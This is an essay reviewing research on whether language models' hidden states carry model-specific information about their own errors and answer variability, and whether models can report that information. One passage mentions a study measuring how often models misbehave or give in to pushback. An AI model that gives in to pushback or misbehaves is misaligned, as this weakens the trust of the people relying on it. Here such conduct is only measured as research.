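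The subtraction is a rough measure, because AUROCs don't add up like quantities of information. It also depends on how much the question-only classifier can extract from a question. An encoder as small as sBERT can detect that a question is about a footballer, but it holds little information about whether the footballer is famous. A large language model usually has that information, and fame makes a correct answer more likely from almost any model. So part of the difference that Seo and colleagues attribute to self-awareness could be information about the question that only a larger model can extract. A better control is another language model of about the same size.

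### Own-state and peer-state probes

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered the same questions greedily, and the researchers recorded which answers were correct. To predict Llama's errors, for example, they trained an own-state probe on Llama's hidden states and peer-state probes on Qwen's and Gemma's. They also trained a probe on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns texts into vectors and does not answer questions.

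The researchers used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the answer began. The researchers trained a probe on every fifth layer, tested each one by tenfold cross-validation and averaged the AUROCs over layers. As a check, they also used small neural networks, which gave similar results.

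On the full test sets, a model's own states generally predicted its errors no better than the best peer model's states did. Gemma was the exception on factual questions, but its states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' errors, so its lead probably reflects richer representations of the questions in general. A model's own states did slightly better than the embedding model on factual questions and no better on mathematics.

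### How agreement can hide an advantage

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that results on the full test sets obscured a real difference. They divide the information in a hidden state into public information, which any model could get from the question, and private information, such as whether this particular model has recalled the fact. A peer's private information is not directly about the model being predicted. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems, so information about whether the peer will succeed is a good predictor of whether the other model will.

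Suppose that Llama and Gemma each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, and each is right alone on 10. A probe that perfectly predicted only whether Gemma would be right would predict Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. A probe of Llama's own states could get the same score using only private information about Llama, and comparing the scores would show no difference between the probes.

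To remove this effect, the researchers trained the probes on all the training questions but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on such questions because Llama is right on them exactly when Gemma is wrong. A retrained peer-state probe could learn to detect Gemma's success and predict the opposite for Llama, which would again look like knowledge about Llama.

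### Facts and mathematics

On the disagreement questions, the own-state probe beat the best peer-state probe in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, and every difference was statistically significant. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5 percent, which is a share of the remaining room for improvement:

(own − best peer) / (1 − best peer)

In AUROC itself, the advantage is smaller. The researchers repeated the analysis with a fourth model, Qwen-3-32B, which also served as a stronger peer for the other three. The table shows the AUROC of the own-state probe minus that of the best peer-state probe, first on all questions and then on those where the models disagree:

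| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 → 0.023 | 0.018 → 0.034 | 0.021 → 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 → 0.032 | 0.000 → 0.018 | −0.012 → 0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.005 → 0.016 | −0.010 → 0.015 | −0.007 → 0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → 0.022 | −0.006 → 0.015 |

On questions where the models disagree, all the differences are significant for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only Llama's is for Mintaka. The advantage of a model's own states is consistent but very small, and both predictors are weak. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034, which closes 6.8 percent of the best peer's gap to a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best peer and 0.53 for Gemma's own states, so even the own-state probe hardly does better than guessing. At the best single layer, Gemma's difference rises to 0.081, but the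 implied AUROC is still only about 0.56.

In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage over another model's, even where the models disagreed. On MATH, the average differences were between −0.004 and −0.011. On GSM1K, the best peer's states outperformed the model's own by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layer for the three smaller models. A lack of private information would not explain a gap this large, since the probes should then perform about equally. But each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 GSM1K problems, so these figures are much less certain than those for facts.

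On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own states also grows with depth. It is about zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and is larger toward the end. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this to memory retrieval. The early layers mostly represent the words of the question, which are the same for every model, and the later layers add what the particular model has retrieved about the subject. A mathematics problem, by contrast, is difficult because of its structure, which any competent model can detect.

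Another experiment supports the emphasis on familiarity. The researchers replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns, and trained probes on the model's states for this text. The probes kept 54 percent of their margin over guessing on Mintaka and about 75 percent on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Much of what predicts a correct answer is therefore present in the model's states even when the text leaves out what the question asks about those names and nouns.

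The mathematics result may also be due to when the probes read the state. They read it before the models began their working, which could run to 2,048 tokens, and a mistake in the tenth step may not be predictable at that point. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that on logic puzzles the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty, while the first tokens of the model's reasoning predicted more. A model's own states might therefore gain an advantage in mathematics once it has begun to work on the problem.

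### Are disagreement questions a fair test?

Questions on which similar models disagree tend to lie at the edge of what the models know, and hidden states might behave differently there for reasons unrelated to private information. Ashuach and colleagues reply that greater difficulty should reduce the performance of both kinds of probe equally, but performance drops more for peer-state probes than for own-state probes.

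Peer-state probes have an extra handicap on questions where the two models disagree, which weakens this reply. On those questions, one model succeeds and the other fails, so anything a probe has learned about the peer's success predicts the wrong outcome. In the example with Llama and Gemma, the probe that detects Gemma's success perfectly has an AUROC of 0.80 on all questions and 0 on the 20 where the models disagree. Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect this handicap rather than extra information in the model's own states.

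Still, the handicap exists only if the peer's states contain information specific to the peer. If all the models' states contained only the same public information, the two probes would make similar predictions and score about the same on any set of questions. The advantage also appears for all three main models, so it can't come from one model having better representations than the rest. The experiment is good evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information about factual recall, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

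Chance disagreements probably make the measured difference smaller. The researchers marked an answer as correct if it contained an accepted form of the right one, so two models could be scored differently only because they worded the same answer differently. When a model finds two answers almost equally likely, a tiny difference in probability could also decide whether it is right. Hidden states can't predict much about such cases, which pull both probes' scores toward 0.5. A more neutral design would keep all the questions, train one probe on the peer's states and another on both models' states, and measure how much the model's own states improve the predictions.

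### Private information about what?

The result for facts counts against the explanation that the probe reads only features of the question, but it doesn't favour the self-directed reading over the world-directed one. Questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are mostly ones where the two models have learned different facts. Each model's state could therefore predict that model's success even if it represents only which answers are likely.

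The retrieval explanation fits this account well. Whether a model retrieves a fact depends on what it has learned, so the result is specific to that model even if none of its states represents the model itself. The disagreement test tends to leave out the more informative questions, where two models know the same facts but behave differently.

Nearly all tests of this kind, including the two main ones above, predict whether an answer is correct. Correctness, unlike variability, depends on facts outside the model, so a success or failure in predicting it does not necessarily hold for variability. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly argues that a model need not represent whether its output matches the world, but that when it refuses to answer, its late hidden states must contain that decision because they produce it.

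The paper tests this by comparing probes with the strongest of four classifiers that use only information such as the question's words, length and subject. For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by about 3 percentage points or less on the paper's own questions. They improved the prediction of whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer by 7.4 points, and by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. The signal is quite shallow, although these gains look like evidence that hidden states carry information about the model's own behaviour. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponds almost exactly to the word "As". The probe therefore detects the next token, and semantic entropy probes might do the same on short answers.

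Correctness can also be easy to read from hidden states. Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states beat the text classifiers by 25 points on PopQA, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. One possible explanation the paper suggests is that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrongly. Such training could lead a model to track its own errors. But the paper has no peer-state probes, so Llama's states might just be better at representing how obscure a question is. That would be the likelier explanation if they also predicted Qwen's errors better than Qwen's own states do.

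### A physics test with a fixed answer

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, chose a target closer to variability. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, changing only an irrelevant detail. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. The floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, and the answer is always 36 joules. A computer algebra program checked that the changed detail could not affect the answer.

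The researchers then measured the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer in each version. They called a problem "sensitive" if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other, a drop in probability of about 40 percent or more. The correct answer is the same in every version, so such a drop reflects a change in the model's output distribution, not in the range of right answers. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 32.

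A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used the frequencies of words in the prompt. The hidden states therefore carry information beyond word frequencies. But the probe's confident mistakes suggest that it partly recognises types of problem. It gave high scores to problems that were set up like sensitive ones but lacked the usual trigger, an irrelevant number very close to the right answer. About 71 percent of the test problems shared a general template with a training problem. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, the probe scored 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.734 in the same test. That is oddly high for shuffled labels, and it means that the 0.750 is not evidence that the probe works on unfamiliar areas.

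A probe for correctness predicted sensitivity just as well, at 0.766, probably because distractions affect the model more on problems that are hard for it. The original probe still reached 0.738 after removing the part of its score that correctness could explain, so difficulty doesn't fully explain its performance.

The two models' results would suit a comparison of own and peer states because Qwen and Llama often differed on which problems were sensitive. They agreed on 88 of 140 problems, or 63 percent, and only 25 were sensitive for both. Agreement between the models would therefore hide much less of any advantage of a model's own states than it does for correctness. Mishra and colleagues report that probes transferred between models scored 0.606 to 0.725, below the 0.760 for Qwen's own probe. But they don't explain the procedure, and moving a trained probe to another model is a different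 test from training a new probe on that model's states. For Llama, the best layer was the input embedding, before any processing, which suggests that its probe relied on the words of the prompt.

### Readers of the visible text

Word frequencies are a weak baseline, and a stronger text classifier can match a hidden-state probe. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Token probabilities gave 0.515 and a word-frequency classifier 0.641, but DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same text, reached 0.770.

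Difficulty also explains a good part of the score. On 1,164 further puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, scored 0.681. Hidden states alone scored 0.683, and all of these together scored 0.734. Adding hidden states to the other predictors thus improved the score by 0.053, but the 95 percent interval for that improvement just includes zero.

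Comparing two attempts at the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty. In 73 pairs where one attempt was right and the other wrong, the probe gave the right one a higher score 74 percent of the time, and a word-frequency classifier did so 75 percent of the time. The states therefore contain information about how a particular attempt is going, but the text seems to contain about as much.

A probe that reads the end of the prompt can't compare attempts at the same question, because they all start from the same hidden state. It can only compare different questions, so any difference between them is a potential shortcut. Tests of whether models can report on their own activations face a related problem. In one such test, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a classifier given only the input embeddings did about as well as the models.

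### What hidden states add to the output

A practical user would also want to know whether hidden states are worth reading when the model's answers and token probabilities are already available. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined five kinds of information into one baseline, including the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities and agreement between samples. They then measured

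gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

The questions were about computer security. In one task, the models had to recall the catalogue codes of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if it contained an invented code. The other task was multiple choice:

| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
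| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

A high AUROC for a probe on its own is a poor guide to how much the probe adds to a baseline. Hidden states alone did best in the recall task, but they added almost nothing there because most errors were already detectable from the codes alone (AUROC 0.983 for Qwen). The gains were larger in multiple choice, although Llama's fell from 0.060 to 0.039 once the baseline included the full text of its response.

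Other studies found similar results. In the physics experiment, a classifier based on the entropy of Qwen's next-token probabilities scored 0.727 against the probe's 0.760, a difference well within the margin of error. Kirin found that an early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which questions to leave unanswered once the agreement between several finished samples was known. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens to predict errors. On new ParaRel subjects, this gave an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.703 from hidden states.

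These results matter for how useful probes are, but they have different implications for what the states represent. If a question-only classifier matches a probe, that supports the question-feature explanation. If token probabilities or agreement between samples match it, that does not count against the self-directed reading, because both measure the model's output distribution. Even a state that represented this distribution perfectly would add nothing to a perfect measurement of it. The entropy of the next token is still an important control, because a probe that only matches it may not contain any forecast of the whole answer.

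### The missing test for semantic entropy

No published study seems to have compared how well probes predict a model's semantic entropy from its own states and from another model's. The original semantic entropy probes use the states of the model whose answers they predict. So do the probes in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), which classify a model's semantic entropy as high or low after the model has read web search results. Ahdritz and colleagues did use a smaller model's states to predict a larger model's uncertainty, but only about single tokens, and they did not probe the larger model's states.

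The same comparison for semantic entropy could work like this:

1. Several models of similar size answer the same questions, and the experimenters estimate each model's semantic entropy from two separate batches of samples.
2. They train probes to predict each model's entropy from its own states, from each peer's states and from a text-embedding model.
3. They add the entropy of the answering model's first token as a further baseline.
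4. They compare the probes on all questions, and again on those where one model's answers vary and another's don't.

The experimenters need the two batches because sampling can make identical models appear to disagree. If two identical models each give a second answer 10 percent of the time, and each is sampled ten times, there is a 45 percent chance that the second answer will turn up for only one of them. Choosing questions by such differences would pick up many that arose by chance, which no hidden state could predict. The experimenters should therefore use one batch to choose the questions and the other to score the probes.

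All probes should read the end of the prompt. After that point, a peer model is reading another model's answer, which may change how it represents uncertainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared a chat model's hidden states on conversations containing its own replies with its hidden states on conversations containing replies from Qwen-2.5-3B. The directions that tracked next-token entropy and related quantities were nearly at right angles in the two cases, even though the model and the format were the same. This difference alone could make a peer-state probe do badly after the answer.

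Semantic entropy also allows a finer measure than a comparison of scores on disagreement questions. The experimenters could train one regression on the text embedding, the first-token entropy and the peer's states, and another that also includes the own states. The quantity of interest would be

gain = R²(text, first token, peer, own) − R²(text, first token, peer)

A gain near zero on a large set of questions would suggest that the probe's signal is mostly public, provided the probes had enough training data to use the extra states. A clear gain would show that the model's own states contain private information about the whole answer, beyond the next token. Some gain is likely on ordinary trivia questions, since answers often vary when a model has failed to recall a fact, and factual recall is where a model's own states had a small advantage in predicting correctness.

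Experimenters could test whether this private information concerns the model or the world by comparing a base model with its instruct version, which shares its pre-training but tends to repeat one answer. If probes on a model's own states lost their advantage on questions where both models had learned all the right answers, the private information would probably be about what each model has learned. If the advantage remained on those questions and first-token entropy could not explain it, that would be much stronger evidence that the information concerns the model itself than any test of correctness can provide.

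## Whether a model can report its own variability

If a model's hidden state contains information about how much its answers vary, the model might also be able to report that variability when asked. An accurate report would be useful evidence that later parts of the model use this information, which a probe's success doesn't show. But a model can also report its variability accurately in other ways, such as by reading its own text or guessing from what similar models usually do.

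### Temperature comes after the hidden state

A probe that reads the hidden state before generation makes the same prediction at every temperature, because the sampling program applies temperature only afterwards. But the model's actual variability changes with temperature. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.44 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2.

Changing the temperature can change how questions rank by entropy, not just the entropy values. Suppose another question leaves only two possible tokens, with equal scores. Its entropy is 0.69 at every temperature, so it is less variable than the first question at temperature 1 (0.69 against 0.83) but more variable at 0.5 (0.69 against 0.44). A probe that outputs one number per question can't rank the pair correctly at both settings. Even if the hidden state contains everything else needed to calculate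 the entropy, it doesn't contain the temperature.

A defender of the self-directed reading can reply that the hidden state represents the spread of answers at a standard temperature. The obvious choice is 1, because sampling then uses the model's learned distribution unmodified, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. The state would then describe a tendency of the model whatever temperature is actually used, much as a fuel consumption figure describes a car however fast someone drives it.

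This reply is reasonable, but it makes the self-directed interpretation harder to test, because temperature 1 is also the setting at which pre-training pushes the model's outputs toward the distribution of text.

### What sampled text reveals

Once the model has begun to answer, its hidden states can carry indirect evidence of the temperature, because the sampled tokens become part of its input. In the three-token example, the least likely token has a probability of 0.016 at temperature 0.5 and 0.186 at temperature 2. One appearance of that token therefore raises the odds that the temperature is 2 rather than 0.5 about twelvefold.

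Evidence about the sampling temperature accumulates over many tokens. When surprise is measured with the model's probabilities at temperature 1, it averages 0.56 nats for tokens sampled at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.09 at 2. A model could in principle compare its average surprise with the 0.83 nats expected at temperature 1. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that hidden states track both the surprise at the last token and the entropy of the next, so they contain the information needed for this comparison.

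Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, uses this evidence to estimate the temperature at which a given model would be most likely to produce a text. The method also works on human writing. Measured with Qwen3 14B, most of the collections he tested had estimated temperatures close to 1, with jokes at 1.1 and Python code at 0.9. People have no sampling temperature, so the estimate describes the text and the model used to measure it. Anyone with the text and a suitable model can make the estimate.

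### Is reading one's own text introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model can introspect in a minimal sense by this route. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two.

Their first example fails the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't do that, and they conclude that it was imitating how human writers describe their work.

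Comșa and Shanahan's second example uses Gemini 1.0 Pro at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they asked the model directly to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge whether its temperature was high or low. At the low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote a surreal sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the judgement through the sentence, so the causal link exists. They chose these examples to clarify a concept and did not measure how often such reports are right.

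They also suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by drafting several answers out of the user's sight and comparing them. Such a report could be quite accurate. The model would in effect be calculating semantic entropy, which does not require the information that a probe finds in the hidden state.

Song, Lederman and colleagues think this definition is too weak in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't introspection in any ordinary sense. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process that takes no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

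Researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models in two studies. In the first, each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged its own temperature. They ran these nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about fictional creatures.

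In the second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared the judgement of the model that wrote each sentence with judgements by the same model in a fresh conversation and by the other models. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the others, and accuracy was no better than chance.

The first study is convincing evidence that these reports follow the style of the text. The second is weaker evidence against privileged access, because comparing judges shows little when all the judges are guessing. One short sentence contains little information about temperature, and two thirds of the prompts specified a style that could mislead the judge. Temperature is also a poor target, since the model can only infer it from the text. A model that fails this test might still be able to report the spread of its scores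 before temperature changes them.

A trained linear probe takes very little compute to run once the model has processed the prompt. If the stricter definition lets outsiders use one, a model's report of its variability would count as introspection only if it were more reliable than the probe. Oddly, this would make it harder for a report to qualify when the state it describes is easier to decode. Song and colleagues would presumably say that a trained probe involves special knowledge, but their definition leaves room for dispute.

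Models have also done poorly at reporting probabilities, which they do have internally. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

### Describing the whole distribution

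Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked whether a model can describe its output distribution in words. A good description might be that the answer is probably Paris but could be Marseille. To score one, they developed a metric called SelfReflect, which works as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and obtain a summary from the same model.
2. Sample another answer and hide one of its words.
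3. Have a second model, the judge, predict the hidden word after reading the summary, and again after reading the 50 answers.
4. Measure how far apart the two predictions are, and average over the hidden words, 50 further answers and all questions.

In symbols, with J for the judge's probabilities and W for the distance between them, the score is

average of W( J(word | question, summary, rest of answer), J(word | question, 50 answers, rest of answer) )

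A perfect summary gives the judge as much information as the samples do, so lower scores are better. If many samples contain the answer "Marseille", a summary that mentions only Paris would make the judge too confident in "Paris". The metric scored good summaries better than ones with altered facts in 99.8 percent of cases, and better than ones with omissions in 94.2 percent. A language model asked to rate the summaries directly favored the good summary over the one with omissions in only 47.9 percent of cases.

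The researchers tested 20 open-weight models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. As a baseline, they scored the model's ordinary greedy answer as if it were a summary. These are some of the scores, in thousandths:

| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
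| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for a summary of the possible answers made the score worse in 15 of the 20 models, left it unchanged in three and improved it by one thousandth in two. The four models trained for long reasoning did no better than the rest. Showing a model 20 of its own samples improved the score in every model except the smallest. These differences look small, but so does the gap between human and model summaries. On one set of questions, people's summaries of samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90 and the model's own summaries scored 88.

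The models can therefore describe a distribution well once they have samples from it. But an outsider could summarise the same samples, so this success is not evidence that the models have access to a hidden state. Their failure without samples counts slightly less against them than it seems to, because the greedy answer is a strong baseline. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half the questions, and for those a single answer is the best summary.

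On 36 percent of all questions, Qwen2.5 72B offered several answers when it reasoned before summarising, although its samples contained only one. Yet its summaries after reasoning included the correct answer more often than greedy answers did (74.1 against 71.3 percent on one set, according to a language model judge). The additional answers were a poor guide to what the model would say, but some were true. This would be expected if the model was listing plausible answers to the question rather than predicting its own. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for all possible answer options, which a model could easily take as a question about the subject. Longer summaries also have more chances to include the right answer.

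Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found an even wider gap between description and behaviour. They told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. This was easy because the prompt contained the numbers, but the same gap appeared in opinion surveys where the prompt did not contain the answer. Asking once for the distribution of human responses produced an estimate about twice as close to the real results as pooling answers from simulated respondents.

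For some of the target distributions, the gap between GPT-4o's top two scores exceeded 14. With a gap of 14, the top option is still about 1,100 times as likely as the second at temperature 2, the highest its developer allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17. A model can evidently represent a wide distribution well enough to describe it even when its own answers barely vary. Jang and colleagues did not ask the model how often it would choose A itself, which would have shown whether it could tell its own distribution from the target.

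### Training a model to predict itself

Models might do better with training. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer hypothetical questions about their own replies, such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They asked for a property of the reply so that a model couldn't pass just by answering the prompt, and they allowed no written reasoning. They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

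To see whether such predictions rely on more than patterns in the examples, they trained other models on the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 percent. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. More examples hardly helped the model predicting another's behaviour, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent. This test is the behavioural counterpart of comparing own-state and peer-state probes, and the advantage of predicting oneself is far larger here than the few points those probes showed for correctness.

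Another of their tests comes closer to measuring variability. Suppose that a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. When asked to predict the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70 percent of the time and "e" 30 percent. Binder and colleagues sampled both replies and predictions 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. On one task, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between its predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The gap was 21.3 points when GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama instead. For most other properties, the effect on Llama was smaller. The training examples contained only each prompt's most likely result, so the model could not have learned the frequencies from them.

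A model whose predictions match these frequencies is not quite reporting its variability, because each prediction is a single letter and the spread appears only when somebody samples many predictions. The model could reproduce the right frequencies without representing them anywhere if it used its usual process for naming an animal and then extracted the second letter. The researchers propose a mechanism of this kind, which they call self-simulation. It would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a single pass can't simulate a whole story.

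### Do predictions follow a change in behaviour?

Binder and colleagues also taught GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. They then asked it to predict its behaviour on new prompts where its replies had changed. The model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

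This is strong evidence that the model had not memorised a description of itself. The model was also doing more than predicting facts, because many of the prompts had no right answer, such as which country should come next in an arbitrary list. But if the model makes its predictions by simulating itself, it runs the same process that produces its replies. Fine-tuning changed that process, so the predictions would change automatically.

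*Can LLMs Introspect?* makes this objection more generally. It distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation. A report shows privileged access if it depends on internal states and can't be worked out from the input alone. In second-order computation, one state represents something about another. A model that simulates itself has privileged access but doesn't necessarily perform second-order computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the evidence similarly. It accepts that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can and attributes this to the model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but finds no proof that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

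Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, looked inside a model during a similar test. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer and trained it to state whether its answer would change without the suggestion. The labels described the model as it was before training and stayed fixed throughout. A penalty discouraged its ordinary behaviour from changing:

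loss = error on explanations + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

The behaviour drifted somewhat anyway, so some labels became false. In those cases, 79 percent of the explanations that matched either the old label or the current behaviour matched the current behaviour, although the training had never rewarded this. The figure was 82 percent for moral judgements about online posts and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the original behaviour better. Guo and colleagues argue that the labels must stay mostly true during training, because otherwise nothing would lead the model to link its explanations to its behaviour.

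They then copied activations from one prompt to another, at one layer and position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, so the states that affect the answer also affect the report about it. Some of that correlation doesn't require an accurate self-report, because both tasks process the same question, and a model trained without the penalty still showed 0.53. The increase to 0.89 is causal evidence of a kind that probe studies usually lack. But the experiment tested whether a hint changes an answer, and nobody seems to have run it on how widely answers vary.

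### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that even untrained models generally predict their own behavior better than their peers predict it (p = 0.021 across tasks). One task comes close to testing whether a model can predict its own variability. The model reasons about a moral dilemma ten times and chooses between two actions each time, which gives an estimate of its choice probabilities. It then predicts ten times, without reasoning, which action it would choose.

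GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. This could happen without the model representing anything about itself, because a model that analyzes a dilemma more carefully will tend to agree with its later reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the prompt, which the researchers suggest leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma.

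Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models misbehave, give in to pushback or answer correctly in various situations, and asked the models to predict these rates. When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. Its predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated better with its behaviour (0.28), as did other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). The self-reports therefore seem to draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed that behaviour.

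Blandfort and Pawar suggest that their results are much worse than those of Binder and colleagues because no single forward pass contains a rate across many different situations. A reply to one prompt, by contrast, takes shape in the pass that produces it, so training can connect a report to it. Answer variability falls somewhere between these cases, since it belongs to a single prompt, which should make it easier to report, but can be observed only across many samples. A model could report it directly only if a hidden state summarised the spread of answers before sampling, and successful probes suggest that something correlated with such a summary is available.

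Training can improve a model's self-reports. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to make three families of open models better at answering questions about their own behaviour, with some transfer to new tasks. But they conclude that the gains don't consistently come from privileged access to the models' own decision processes.

### Comparing a probe with a report

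The most direct way to find out whether a model can report the information a probe decodes is to test both on the same trials. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) did this for artificial disturbances in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them and asked it which sentence they had altered. A linear probe predicted the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

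| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, nearly perfect information was present at the position where the model had to answer, but the model didn't use it. The probe even reached 37.2 percent in a network with random weights. Reporting improved later without chat training, but it depended heavily on the experimental setup. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent. So a model may fail to report information that a probe can read from its hidden states.

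Reports and probes can also disagree when nobody has altered the activations. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their own wellbeing, impulsivity and other traits over ten turns of conversation, while probes measured the same traits from the models' hidden states. The ratings changed significantly in 26 of 32 combinations of model and trait, but generally did not change with the probe scores.

An experimenter could easily make the same comparison for answer variability by asking a model that always answers "blue" how many times out of 100 it would name each colour, and applying a semantic entropy probe to the original question. If the model predicted "blue" nearly every time while other models given the same request didn't, it would be reporting something specific to itself. If it predicted a wide spread of colours while the probe predicted low entropy, the probe would be detecting information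 about the model's behaviour that the model had not reported. The experimenter should fix the temperature at 1 and state it in the request, because the correct answer depends on it.
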